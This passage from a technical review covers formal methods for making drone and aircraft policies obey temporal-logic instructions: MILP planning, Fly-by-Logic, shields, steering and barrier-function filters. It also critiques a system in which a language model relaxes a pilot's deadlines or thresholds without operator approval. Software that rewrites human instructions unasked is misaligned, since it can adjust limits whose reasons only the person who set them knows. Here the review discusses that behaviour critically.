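Supplying the formula as a graph also worked better than adding it to the written instructions. Satisfaction on familiar formulas was 82.0 per cent with the graph and 66.5 per cent with the text. The gap was smaller for formulas with new numbers, where satisfaction was 74.8 per cent with the graph and 70.1 per cent with the text.

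Even so, Logic-VLA failed to satisfy the formula in roughly one run out of five, or one in four when the formula had new numbers. Wang and colleagues do not separate failures where the quadcopter broke a prohibition from those where it never reached a goal. The simulator updated the quadcopter's position to follow the model's predictions, so the test shows little about whether a real quadcopter could fly the path in wind.

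The running example would also need more than Wang and colleagues tested. Their formulas combine "always", "eventually", "and" and "or" with limits on the quadcopter's coordinates, so they can express a keep-out area and a deadline but not a clearance. The formula stays the same throughout a run, and the inputs they describe include no clock or record of completed steps.

*Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) extends the idea to formulas with a timed "until", again represented as graphs. Its propositions describe objects rather than airspace, such as whether one object is on another or whether something is closed.

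## Planners built from the formula, and instructions that cannot be met

The policies described so far learn to satisfy formulas from practice or examples, and even the best sometimes fail. A planner instead uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to compute a path that satisfies the formula, or to prove that no such path exists in the model. A learned policy can then fly the path. Any flight within the path's robustness corridor also satisfies the formula, so the policy only needs to follow the path closely and on time. Engineers can test that skill once, because it stays the same when the instruction changes.

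### Writing a clause as linear inequalities

Many planners turn the formula into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. In Ping and colleagues' encoding for drones, these variables are each 0 or 1. Each part of the formula has one such variable per time step, which can be 1 only if that part holds at that step. The other variables are the drone's positions, speeds and accelerations, which are related by linear equations of motion.

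Take the deadline clause of the running example, "come within 500 metres of H at some moment in the first 600 seconds", with one time step every ten seconds. Distance to a point is not a linear function of position, so a square has to replace the circle around H. A square that extends 350 metres from H in each direction fits inside the circle. With H at the origin and the aircraft at (xₖ, yₖ) at step k, the clause becomes:

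350 − xₖ + M(1 − zₖ) ≥ γ

350 + xₖ + M(1 − zₖ) ≥ γ

350 − yₖ + M(1 − zₖ) ≥ γ

350 + yₖ + M(1 − zₖ) ≥ γ

z₀ + z₁ + … + z₆₀ ≥ 1

Here M is a number larger than any distance on the map, which is why engineers call these "big-M" constraints, and γ is a safety margin of zero or more. If zₖ is 1, the M term vanishes and the aircraft must be inside the square at step k with γ metres to spare. If zₖ is 0, the huge M makes the first four lines true wherever the aircraft is. The last line requires at least one switch to be on. "Eventually" has become an "or" over 61 time steps, and "always" becomes an "and" in the same way. (Ping and colleagues give every inequality its own switch, but one per step is enough here.)

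For a rectangular R, the keep-out clause needs four switches per step, one for each side, and at least one of the four must be on. The two clauses together use 305 switches. A general-purpose optimisation program, called a solver, then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Ping and colleagues set it to favour a large γ and gentle control inputs.

A solver can also prove that no solution exists, whereas a failed training run doesn't show whether the task was impossible or the training was too short. But solving can take a long time, because each switch doubles the number of on-off combinations. Solvers rule out most combinations without trying them, but *Optimal Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Karaman, 2009) warns that such planners generally take exponential time and may not find even a workable plan within a reasonable time limit.

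The constraints also apply only at the time steps. At 100 metres per second, an aircraft covers a kilometre between steps and could cut across a corner of R without being inside it at any step. A margin of 500 metres prevents this, because the aircraft is never more than five seconds from a position that the program has checked. One-second steps reduce the margin needed to 50 metres but raise the number of switches to about 3,000. *A Geometric Decision Procedure for STL Feasibility and Repair* (Malik, 2026) reports that in tests of MILP planning on simulated drones, most of the completed plans violated the formula between time steps.

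The proof and the plan also depend on how accurate the model is. Ping and colleagues treat the drone as a point that can accelerate in any direction, up to a limit, in still air. That is reasonable for a quadcopter in light wind, but not for an aeroplane, which must stay above its stalling speed. Their model would allow a plan in which the aeroplane stops in mid-air to wait.

If clearance, c, were an ordinary variable in the program, the solver would set it to 1 at the first step and plan a path straight through R. Ping and colleagues avoid this in a similar task by requiring a drone to visit an "authorization region", where it can obtain authorisation, before it may enter a restricted corridor. When a controller has to grant clearance, the planner must treat c as an input, assume for safety that clearance never comes, and plan again if it does.

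### Scheduling several vehicles

Karaman and Frazzoli's *Complex Mission Optimization for Multiple-UAVs using Linear Temporal Logic* (2008) applied MILP to a higher level of planning. Its program takes the flying time between every pair of places and determines which vehicle visits which target, and when, but does not compute flight paths. The time steps are events rather than fixed intervals, and the solver sets when each event happens, so the number of steps stays small even if the mission lasts hours.

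Karaman and Frazzoli's example is a rescue in a city with three enemy groups, two missile sites and four vehicles. The mission is to destroy group 3 and either group 1 or group 2. Vehicles 1 and 2 may not attack group 1 until another vehicle has destroyed the missile site that protects it. This rule uses weak until, as does the clearance rule in the running example. If the plan destroys group 2, vehicle 4 must also deliver medical supplies to a particular base.

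The plan with the least total travel time uses only vehicle 4, a slow ground unit that the missiles do not threaten. When Karaman and Frazzoli reduced its speed from 12 to 10 miles per hour, the best plan changed completely, with vehicle 3 destroying the missile site and vehicle 1 then attacking groups 1 and 3. Each version took at most two seconds to solve. The program found the new plan from the updated travel times alone, whereas an operator would have had to notice that a small loss of speed called for different vehicles.

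The method guarantees that the schedule satisfies the formula under two main conditions. Every proposition must start false and become true at most once, and operators such as "until" may apply only to single propositions or their negations. "The aircraft is inside R" breaks the first condition because an aircraft can enter and leave, but "the aircraft has entered R" meets it. The vehicles must also keep to the schedule. If a headwind delays only vehicle 3, vehicle 1 could arrive before the missile site is gone, unless someone tells it to wait.

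The 2008 method handles order but not deadlines written in the formula. Karaman's thesis adds metric temporal logic, which puts time limits on the operators. It also offers process algebra, a simpler language that can express fewer instructions but allows a much faster search. The search finds a workable plan in polynomial time and then keeps improving it, which would suit a crew that needs a legal plan quickly.

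### Fly-by-Logic

*Fly-by-Logic* (Pant, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) does without the switches. Its planner adjusts a drone's waypoints to increase a smoothed version of the formula's robustness, much as a training algorithm adjusts a policy. The waypoints are one second apart and joined by smooth curves. Limits on the distance between waypoints keep speed and acceleration within what the drone can do.

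The planner samples the curve every 50 milliseconds and tests the samples against a stricter formula, with distances and time windows tightened enough to allow for the farthest the drone can move between samples. If the samples satisfy this formula by a sufficient margin, the whole continuous path satisfies the original formula.

In simulation, each drone had to reach a goal box within six seconds, avoid a forbidden box and keep clear of the other drones. Pant and colleagues ran 100 tests with random starting positions for each fleet size.

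| Drones | Mean time to find a satisfying plan | Mean time to maximise the margin | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 s | 0.3 s | 24.7 cm |
| 4 | 0.24 s | 1.9 s | 14.9 cm |
| 8 | 0.65 s | 15.9 s | 7.3 cm |
| 16 | 1.58 s | 32.2 s | 2.8 cm |

BluSTL, a general mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) tool, took 1.2 seconds to maximise the margin for one drone. With two or more drones, it ran for several minutes and returned only plans that violated the formula. Pant and colleagues point out that BluSTL accepts many kinds of system, while their planner is specific to multirotor drones.

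The guarantee assumes that the drones follow the curves almost perfectly, an assumption Pant and colleagues checked on small quadcopters. The last column shows that with 16 drones, a controller that strays 3 centimetres from the plan could violate the formula. A learned policy that tracks well enough for one drone may therefore be too inaccurate for a crowded fleet.

Unlike a MILP solver, this kind of search cannot prove that an instruction is impossible. When the drones had to stop at every waypoint, the planner failed in up to half of the tests with more than five drones. Some of those missions may have had solutions that the search missed.

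A second paper with the short title *Fly-by-Logic* (Pant, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool built on the method. An operator sets up a fleet's missions through a simple interface, and the software translates them into STL and plans the flights.

### Adding a learned part: Learning-to-Fly

Planning for all drones together becomes slow as their number grows. In 2020, Rodionova and colleagues let each drone plan alone with the Fly-by-Logic method and added a learned component to resolve conflicts in flight. The drones manoeuvre within the "robustness tubes" described earlier.

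When two drones find that their planned paths come too close in the next four seconds, the program works in two stages:

1. A neural network chooses, for every tenth of a second, one of six ways to separate them, such as "drone 2 passes above drone 1".
2. An optimisation program looks for a new path for drone 1 that achieves this separation without leaving its tube. If it finds none, drone 2 moves as well.

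The network learned from 14,000 conflicts that a MILP solver had resolved. Rodionova and colleagues then tested the whole method on 10,000 new conflicts. The table shows how often each method separated the drones, for tubes of different widths.

| How the program chose the separation | Tube radius 0.5 times the required separation | 0.95 times | 1.15 times | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
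| At random | 31.1% | 60.9% | 66.1% | 2 ms |
| Whichever gap is largest | 52.9% | 83.6% | 99.4% | 4 ms |
| Learning-to-Fly | 90.1% | 99.9% | 100% | 9 ms |
| MILP | 100% | 100% | 100% | 68.5 s |

The MILP solver always found an answer, but it took more than a minute on average, when the conflict was only seconds away. The learned method was about 7,300 times as fast. If its network makes a poor choice, the second stage finds no safe pair of paths and reports failure, so the error is caught as long as the model of the drones is right.

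The second stage treats the tubes as fixed limits and comes as close to the required separation as they allow. So in the narrowest tubes, about one conflict in ten ended with both drones keeping to their missions but flying too close together. Any pilot would miss a deadline to avoid a collision, and Rodionova and colleagues suggest replanning the missions in such cases, which in effect relaxes the tubes.

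The test covered two cooperating drones that shared their plans and needed a separation of only 10 centimetres. It is best read as an early demonstration that a learned component can do the slow part of planning while conventional optimisation checks the result.

### Planning against the environment

Unlike these planners, reactive synthesis plans for a clearance that may or may not come. It treats the task as a game in which the aircraft makes a move, the environment responds in any way the model allows, and the aircraft wins if the formula holds. The aim is to find a strategy, which specifies a move for every situation, that wins whatever the environment does.

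Suppose the edge of R is 200 seconds from the start and crossing R to reach H takes another 200. Flying around R to H takes 550 seconds from the start, or 380 from the edge. One winning strategy is to fly to the edge, cross if the controller has granted clearance, and otherwise go around, for a total of 580 seconds. The aircraft can circle at the edge for 20 seconds before it must turn away. If the formula uses strong until, no strategy wins, because the controller might never grant clearance.

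In 2013, Ulusoy, Marrazzo and colleagues in Calin Belta's group at Boston University computed a strategy of this kind in *Temporal Logic Control for an Autonomous Quadrotor in a Nondeterministic Environment*. Their small quadrotor flew over a model city with a base and four other regions. Projectors coloured each region to show a reward or a kind of damage, and the quadrotor identified it only on arrival. Region 1, for example, could hold reward 1 or reward 2. The mission was to collect either reward 1 or both rewards 2 and 3, return to base, and never suffer both kinds of damage.

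The software pairs the map with an automaton for the formula, as in the product process described earlier. It then repeatedly updates an estimate of the longest distance still to fly:

J(q, a) = max over q′ of [ w(q, q′) + J(q′) ]

Here q is the current situation, a is the next region to visit, q′ is a situation that could follow, w is the length of the leg, and J(q′) is the estimate for q′ if the quadrotor chooses its best move there. The maximum represents the environment's move. The quadrotor then chooses the region with the lowest J. If J is finite at the start, the strategy completes the mission whatever the regions turn out to contain.

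On one flight, the quadrotor found reward 1 in region 1 and went straight home, arriving after about 3 metres. On another, it found reward 2 in region 1 and then damage 1 in region 2. It could not risk region 4, which might hold damage 2. If it had returned to region 1, it might have found reward 2 again, and this could have repeated forever. The strategy sent it to region 3, which always held reward 3, and then home. That flight was about 10 metres long, the worst case for this strategy.

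Guarding against the worst case can be wasteful. In the clearance example, going round R from the start has the lowest worst-case time, 550 seconds. A planner that minimizes worst-case time would therefore choose that route even if controllers granted clearance 99 times in 100 and crossing saved 150 seconds. The pilot may prefer the strategy that goes to the edge first, since it also meets the deadline in every case.

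The guarantee depends on a complete list of what the environment can do, and it is void if a region ever holds something not on the list. Ulusoy and colleagues also assumed that the quadrotor always reads a region correctly, and a motion-capture system supplied its position to within a millimetre. The planner ignored the quadrotor's dynamics and used straight lines, which a separate controller had to follow. Each of these assumptions would need its own evidence outdoors.

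### When no plan exists

Suppose the only legal route to H is 65 kilometres long and the aircraft's top speed is 100 metres per second. After 600 seconds, it is still 5 kilometres short. A planner can detect this before departure, whereas a learned policy might set off anyway and either arrive late or fly through R. The pilot also needs to know which part of the instruction to change.

Ping and colleagues built a system that makes the change itself. It works in five steps:

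1. The solver finds an irreducible infeasible set, a group of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one of them were removed.
2. The software traces those constraints back to clauses of the formula and the times at which they apply.
3. A large language model reads the original instruction, the formula and the conflict. For each conflicting condition, it chooses whether the time limit or the numerical threshold may give way.
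4. The solver finds how far to relax the chosen part, with a penalty on the total amount.
5. The software writes the new number into the formula, and the solver plans again from the beginning.

The language model is not given the conditions for obstacles and no-fly zones, so it cannot relax them. It also cannot choose the size of a change. In the 65-kilometre example, it could extend the deadline to 645 seconds, the time at which the aircraft comes within 500 metres of H, or let a distance of 5 kilometres count as "reaching" H. Extending the deadline is closer to what the pilot meant. Ping and colleagues added the language model because a solver that only minimises a penalty cannot take the pilot's meaning into account.

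Ping and colleagues illustrate the repair with a simulated drone that must reach a goal within 20 seconds and always avoid an obstacle. The obstacle lies directly in the way, and the drone, with a top speed of 5 metres per second, cannot get round it in time. The language model relaxed the time limit to 30 seconds and left the obstacle and the goal unchanged, and the solver then found a path. They report only this repair in detail and give no success rate over many, so the example does not show how often the language model makes a good choice.

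They also flew a DJI Matrice 300 quadcopter outdoors. The instruction was to search three areas within 60 seconds and avoid the five no-fly zones. Computers on the ground translated the instruction, planned the path and sent the plan to the drone by radio. The drone searched all three areas in time, stayed out of the zones and found a person waiting for rescue. This was a single flight of a feasible instruction, so it did not test the repair, and a system that failed half the time could easily have succeeded once. The flight does show that the parts can work together on a real aircraft.

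### Who should approve the change

The system starts the repair automatically, and Ping and colleagues describe no step at which the operator approves the new formula. That hardly matters when a simulated drone arrives ten seconds late. In real airspace, a deadline may exist because fuel will run out or another aircraft will need the holding point, and extending it could be more dangerous than clipping the edge of a closed area. The rule "never relax safety clauses" protects only clauses that someone has marked as safety clauses, and a deadline is written the same way in the formula whatever the reason for it.

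The person who set a limit is most likely to know the reason for it. A pilot or mission planner who asked for 600 seconds can accept 645, but only the controller can open area R. Pilots already follow this practice when they answer "unable" to an instruction they cannot carry out, and the controller then issues another. Software could do the same by reporting the conflict and proposing a repair, which would also give the pilot a chance to catch a bad translation. Ping and colleagues' translator reproduced the reference formula for 98 per cent of its test sentences, but automatically repairing one of the incorrect formulas would mean adjusting an instruction that nobody gave.

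A person can judge a repair only if the software states its effect plainly. In one of Malik's examples, a robot must reach a region within 2 seconds and then stay there for 8. It cannot arrive before 3.75 seconds, so the smallest sufficient extension of the deadline is 1.75 seconds. Malik ran a MILP repair method from 2016, from the same work that supplied Ping and colleagues with their diagnosis step. The repaired formula read:

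F[3.8, 10] G[3.8, 10] (inside the region)

The new numbers set a later deadline and also cut the required stay from 8 seconds to 6.2. The planned path left the region by 5 millimetres between two time steps.

Malik's own method kept the full 8 seconds and took about a quarter of a millisecond, compared with about one second for the MILP method. But it extended the deadline by 14.6 seconds, more than eight times the necessary amount. Its cautious test can reject an instruction that has a valid plan, so the method may propose relaxing an instruction that needed no change. An operator who saw only "repair successful" would not know that one repair shortened the stay and the other added unnecessary delay.

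### Ranking the rules in advance

Sometimes there is no time for approval. If R closes while the aircraft is inside it, every path breaks the rule for at least a few seconds. Minimum-violation planning keeps the formula unchanged and looks for the path that breaks it least, according to priorities people set beforehand. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) review several ways to set those priorities and develop one for road vehicles in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*.

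The most common method is to give each rule a weight and add up the weighted violations. Halder and colleagues note that suitable weights depend heavily on the situation and are hard to tune. The alternative is a strict ranking, or lexicographic order, in which a lower rule matters only when two paths do equally well on every rule above it. The table applies both methods to three ways of reaching H late or illegally, with one point per metre inside R and one per second of delay.

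| Path | Deepest point inside R | Delay | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through R | 3,000 m | 0 s | 3,000 |
| Clip the corner of R | 10 m | 30 s | 40 |
| Go round | 0 m | 45 s | 45 |

Clipping the corner scores better than going round under the weighted total. If the keep-out rule is ranked above the deadline, going round ranks higher for any shape of R and any delay. Penalties in a training reward have the same weakness as the weighted total.

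A strict ranking of rules can give too much weight to small differences on a higher rule. If every path enters R, it ranks a path that goes 9.9 metres deep and arrives eight minutes late above one that goes 10 metres deep and arrives on time. The usual way to compute a ranked plan is also slow, because the program solves one optimisation problem per rule and carries each result into the next.

Halder and colleagues address both problems by rounding violations to steps and combining them into a single number. Suppose depth and delay each have 64 steps, numbered 0 to 63. The combined number is 64 times the depth step plus the delay step, so one extra step of depth always adds more than the longest possible delay. Rounding discards differences smaller than a step. An ordinary solver can minimise the combined number. The steps can vary in size, so a designer can make them fine near zero, where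 a small incursion matters, and coarse elsewhere.

In Halder and colleagues' driving example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and a car must leave the lane to pass it. Avoiding a collision ranks highest. The best path passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, even though a path that never returns would make slightly more progress. One could instead write an exception into the lane rule for every such case, but they consider this cumbersome and often impossible to do completely.

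They also describe rulebooks, which rank some pairs of rules and leave others unranked. This avoids inventing an order when nobody can say which of two rules matters more. But the planner may end up with several paths, none better than the others, and still need a way to choose between them.

Aviation already ranks some of its rules, as in the Überlingen case, because two crews with seconds left cannot negotiate. Before departure, the planner has time to show the pilot a repaired deadline and wait for an answer. In flight, it could use the ranking at once to choose a path, then ask the crew to approve any lasting change to the instruction as soon as they have time to consider it.

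## Steering and overriding a learned policy in flight

Training and planning happen before the policy acts, so they don't determine what it will do at a given moment in flight. Onboard software can check each action against the formula as the policy proposes it. The gentlest option is steering, which makes legal actions more likely without ruling out the others. A shield replaces any action that could lead to a violation, but it needs a worst-case model of the aircraft. Without such a model, a program can forecast the next moments of flight from recorded data and override the policy if it predicts a violation.

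### Steering a policy that imitates pilots

At an airport without a control tower, pilots avoid each other by flying a standard rectangular circuit. An arriving aircraft flies parallel to the runway, opposite to the landing direction (the downwind leg). It then turns towards the runway's extended centre line (the base leg) and descends along that line to land (final). Pilots fly the circuit in many ways, so a policy that imitates them may not learn the underlying rule.

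In *Follow The Rules*, Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022) added the rule while the policy was running. They trained the policy on 111 days of second-by-second aircraft positions from transponder records at Pittsburgh-Butler Regional Airport. The policy takes the last 11 seconds of flight and a destination, and predicts what a pilot would do over the next 20 seconds.

The policy does not fly the aircraft directly. It guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the flight and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. The search chooses from 30 standard manoeuvres, each lasting 20 seconds, and at every branch it follows the manoeuvre a with the highest score:

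U(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c₁ P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) + c₂ H(s, a)

- Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through a. A position has a high value if many real aircraft flew there.
- P is the probability that the imitation policy gives to a, and N counts visits. The middle term therefore favours manoeuvres that pilots would probably choose and that the search has seldom tried.
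- H is the average robustness of the STL formula on the simulated flights that pass through a.

The constants c₁ and c₂ weight the last two terms. Suppose an aircraft can either fly straight in (Q = 0.8, H = −0.3) or join the downwind leg (Q = 0.5, H = 0.2), and the middle term is equal for both and can be left out. If c₂ is 0.5, flying straight in scores higher, at 0.65 against 0.60. If c₂ is 1, joining the downwind leg scores higher, at 0.70 against 0.50. The rule is one of three considerations, and its weight has to be tuned, like a penalty in a training reward.

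Even a well-chosen weight doesn't make the rule binding, because the program picks the manoeuvre at random, in proportion to how often the search visited each one. If 90 of 100 visits went to the downwind turn, the aircraft still does something else one time in ten. Aloor and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee of satisfying the formula. The method's advantage is that an operator can change the formula without retraining the policy.

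### What the landing formula leaves out

The landing formula nests one "eventually" inside another:

F (downwind ∧ F (base ∧ F G final))

The formula requires the aircraft to be on the downwind leg at some moment, on base at that moment or later, and on final from some later moment onwards. On a finite recording, the last condition holds whenever the recording ends on final. The formula does not restrict what happens between these moments.

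| What the aircraft does | Formula |
|---|---|
| Downwind, base, final | holds |
| Base, downwind, base again, final | holds |
| Downwind, a 30-kilometre detour through closed airspace, base, final | holds |
| Downwind, final, back to base, final | holds |
| Straight in: base, final | fails |

The second flight crosses the base leg before joining the circuit, possibly in front of another aircraft already on it. The designer could forbid this by adding ¬(base ∨ final) U downwind, which keeps the aircraft out of both later regions until it has flown the downwind leg. Forbidding the detour requires a keep-out clause or a deadline. Imitation makes such flights less likely, since few pilots in the records will have flown them, but the formula alone would accept them.

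### What steering achieved

Aloor and colleagues tested the method in a simulator on 100 random pairs of start and destination. A run succeeded if the aircraft reached its destination. The table compares the search with and without the robustness term, in both cases with the better of their two imitation policies.

| Task | Success without STL | Success with STL |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off to the north | 0.0 | 1.0 |
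| Take-off to the south | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Take-off to the east | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Take-off to the west | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Landing from the north | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Landing from the south | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Landing from the east | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Landing from the west | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The overall gain is large, but it is probably weaker evidence of rule-following than it seems. The take-off formula is "eventually reach the destination region", so its robustness gives the search a measure of distance to the destination. The value map that supplies Q records where aircraft usually fly, whatever their destination. Much of the improvement on take-off, from almost nothing to almost perfect, may therefore come from giving the search information about where the destination is.

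Landing is the better test of the rule, and the results there vary by direction of arrival. Arrivals from the east succeeded no more often with the formula than without it. If the 100 pairs were spread evenly, each row covers only about a dozen flights, so the differences between directions could partly be chance.

Aloor and colleagues also report an "STL score", the average fraction of the available robustness that the flights achieved. It rose from 0.4 to 0.8 overall. They do not report the share of flights that satisfied the formula. For landings from the east, the score was 0.8 although only three flights in ten reached the runway. The simulator did not model wind, and they list flight tests as future work.

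### How a shield works out which actions to block

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a shield built before the flight by computing every state from which the aircraft can satisfy a safety formula indefinitely. In flight, the shield blocks any action that could take the aircraft out of that set of states. Computing the set means solving a game of the kind used in reactive synthesis, which requires an automaton for the formula and a simplified model of how the aircraft and its surroundings can behave.

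For the clause ¬r W c, "stay out of R unless cleared", take an aircraft that covers 100 metres between decisions and needs 300 metres to turn away from R. The program starts with all situations in which the formula is still unbroken, then repeatedly removes those from which the aircraft could be forced out of the set:

1. It removes situations where the aircraft is uncleared, heading straight for R and less than 100 metres away. Whatever the policy does, the aircraft will be inside at the next step.
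2. It removes those less than 200 metres away, because every action leads to a situation removed in the first round.
3. It removes those less than 300 metres away, for the same reason.
4. It finds nothing more to remove. From 300 metres, the aircraft can start turning at once and end up flying along the edge.

What remains is called the winning region. An uncleared aircraft 350 metres from R and heading for it is still in the winning region, but flying straight on would take it to 250 metres, which is outside. The shield therefore blocks "straight on" and allows the turn. It does this even though clearance might arrive in the next second, because the model also allows the controller to stay silent. Once clearance arrives, the automaton moves to its "cleared" state, where every position is in the winning region, so the shield stops interfering.

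When clearance can lapse, the formula becomes G (r → c). If the controller may withdraw clearance at any moment, the aircraft could be deep inside R when that happens. By the same calculation, the shield would keep even a cleared aircraft out, because only staying out guarantees that the formula is never violated. Pilots would not accept this, so the designer has to add an assumption, such as a minimum notice before withdrawal, or change the rule to allow time to leave.

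Alshiekh and colleagues show the same kind of planning ahead with a water tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. This limit follows from the formula and the model together, in a game with 602 states, rather than being written into the formula.

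A game for an aircraft would be much larger. A map of 200 by 200 cells with 16 headings has 640,000 combinations, without counting altitude, speed or the automaton, and a clock that counts to 600 multiplies that by 600. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the model needs to include only what matters for the rule, so a keep-out shield could ignore the fuel state or the camera.

### Attaching the shield to a policy

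A shield can either give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from or check the policy's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement works with a policy that has already been trained, and the policy needs no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the policy rank its actions so that the shield can substitute the highest-ranked safe action instead of an arbitrary one.

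They prove that the shield enforces the formula and blocks an action only if the model allows that action to lead to an unavoidable violation. Both results depend on the model covering everything the real aircraft might do. If a tailwind stretches the turn from 300 metres to 360, an aircraft that starts turning at 300 metres enters R through actions the shield allows. A larger allowance fixes this, but the shield then interferes more, turning the aircraft away earlier even on calm days. A false report of clearance also disables the shield.

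A shield can also run during training, so that the policy explores without breaking the rule. But the policy may then never learn to obey the rule without the shield. If training gives an unsafe action the reward earned by its safe replacement, the trained policy may keep proposing the unsafe action. Penalising the unsafe action discourages it but may not eliminate it. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training in both cases.

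### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

A shield of this kind cannot enforce a liveness property such as "eventually reach H". It blocks actions that could make a violation unavoidable. Another lap of a holding pattern doesn't do this as long as H remains reachable afterwards, so the shield would allow each such lap and the aircraft could circle forever.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, instead push the policy towards the goal. Their shield counts how often the aircraft could have made progress but did not, and adds γ times that count to the probability of the actions that would make progress. It then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If a policy starts another lap with probability 0.98 and leaves for H with probability 0.02, and γ is 0.1, after ten laps the score for leaving is 0.02 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.02, which rescales to a probability of 1.02 / 2.00,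 or 51 per cent. The shield also deletes any action whose probability falls below a threshold, so it eventually removes circling.

Anand and colleagues prove that a policy filtered in this way satisfies the formula if it starts in a state where that is possible and the map of possible moves is correct. An operator can raise γ during the flight, for example when the battery runs low. They demonstrate the method with a robot on a grid. A policy that satisfies "eventually" could still act too late for a pilot.

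A shield can enforce the requirement to reach H once that requirement has a deadline. The set of acceptable positions shrinks as time passes, because the aircraft must always be close enough to H to arrive on time. In the earlier example where an aircraft waits at the edge of R for clearance, a shield for both clauses would allow 20 seconds of circling and then force it to fly around R.

That calculation assumes that the aircraft always moves as intended. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, allow for moves that go wrong. Say the goal is d steps away, k steps remain, and each move goes wrong with probability at most ε. A wrong move wastes one step and may set the aircraft back by another, so the aircraft can afford (k − d)/2 of them, rounded down to a whole number m. The chance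 of arriving in time is then at least

the sum, for i from 0 to m, of [k! / (i! (k − i)!)] εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

With ε = 0.1 and H ten steps away, the bound is 84 per cent if 14 steps remain and 66 per cent if 12 remain. If the operator requires at least 70 per cent, the program removes any action whose worst outcome would leave the aircraft ten steps away with only 12 steps remaining. If no action passes this test, the program steers the aircraft to the goal by the shortest route. While there is time to spare, the program does not restrict the policy.

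In a test of this method, a simulated drone on an 8-by-8 grid had to pick up a parcel, deliver it and return to base within 62 steps, and it earned reward for flying over areas worth monitoring. The required satisfaction probability was 0.7, and the drone completed the delivery task in 85.3 per cent of 400,000 training episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task succeeded in 35.8 per cent of the same number of episodes, because the early ones mostly failed. The bound relies on a wrong move causing only a small setback, which is reasonable for a drone that can hover, but an aeroplane that misses a turn may have to fly a whole circuit to return to the same place.

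### Barrier functions

Shields based on games divide the world into a finite number of situations. Barrier functions do a similar job for continuous positions and speeds. The designer picks a function h that is positive where the aircraft is safe and negative where it is not, such as the distance to R. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = 0.2h per second, an aircraft 1,000 metres from R may approach it at up to 200 metres per second, one at 250 metres may approach at up to 50, and one at the edge may not approach at all. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses a filter that picks, from the control inputs that obey the inequality, the one closest to the flight controller's choice. Far from R, the controller's choice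 already obeys the inequality, so the filter doesn't change it.

An aeroplane cannot follow this simple version because it must roll before it can turn. Flying straight at R at 100 metres per second, it would have to change course instantly when it reached the limit at 500 metres. Molnar and colleagues therefore build functions that also account for speed, heading and bank angle, and show in simulation that an aircraft can avoid another aircraft and two boundaries at once. Their proof assumes unlimited control inputs, and they note that simply capping the inputs at what the aircraft can do loses the formal guarantee.

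Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, deal with those limits by keeping an escape manoeuvre ready. At every moment, their program simulates a level 180-degree turn from the aircraft's current state. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and φ is the bank angle, so at 100 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank it is about 590 metres. The program takes the lowest value of h along the simulated turn, which is the robustness of "always safe" on that path, and also checks that the turn is completed. It then mixes the pilot's command with the escape command:

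u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_escape, with λ = e^(−βh*)

Here h* is the simulation result (or zero if negative), and β sets how abruptly the program takes over. The program flies when the escape turn would only just succeed (λ close to 1), and the pilot flies when there is ample room (λ close to 0).

They flew the system on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to cross a boundary in the air, leave an altitude band between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and break load limits of 0.2 and 4 g. The aircraft stayed inside the boundary and the altitude band throughout. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll into the forbidden area while the aircraft flew along its edge.

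The measured load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the program capped the command and the aircraft slightly overshot it. Singletary and colleagues count every test point as a success, which is fair for a system meant to protect a pilot from blacking out, but the STL formula "always at most 4 g" would be false on those recordings. The aircraft also bobbed up and down near the altitude limits as control alternated between the pilot and the program.

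A human pilot gave the commands, but the filter treats a learned policy's commands the same way, so the tests are strong evidence that such filters can work on a fast jet. They are weaker evidence for temporal instructions, because the limits stayed in force throughout each test.

An automaton can supply the missing "until". Li, Serlin and colleagues (2019) derive the barrier constraints from the formula's automaton in *A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning*. In each automaton state, the filter keeps the robot away from anything that would trigger a transition to a state where the task can no longer succeed. In the running example, the filter would enforce a positive distance from R in the "waiting" state and drop that constraint in the "cleared" state. The filter leaves reaching the goal to the learned policy.

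Li and colleagues used the method to train two robot arms to cook and serve hot dogs. The filter kept the arms inside their safe regions throughout training, while a penalty used in its place made violations milder over time but did not prevent them. The filtered policies also succeeded at the task more often, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to longer practice runs, since a violation ended the run.

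### Monitoring a forecast

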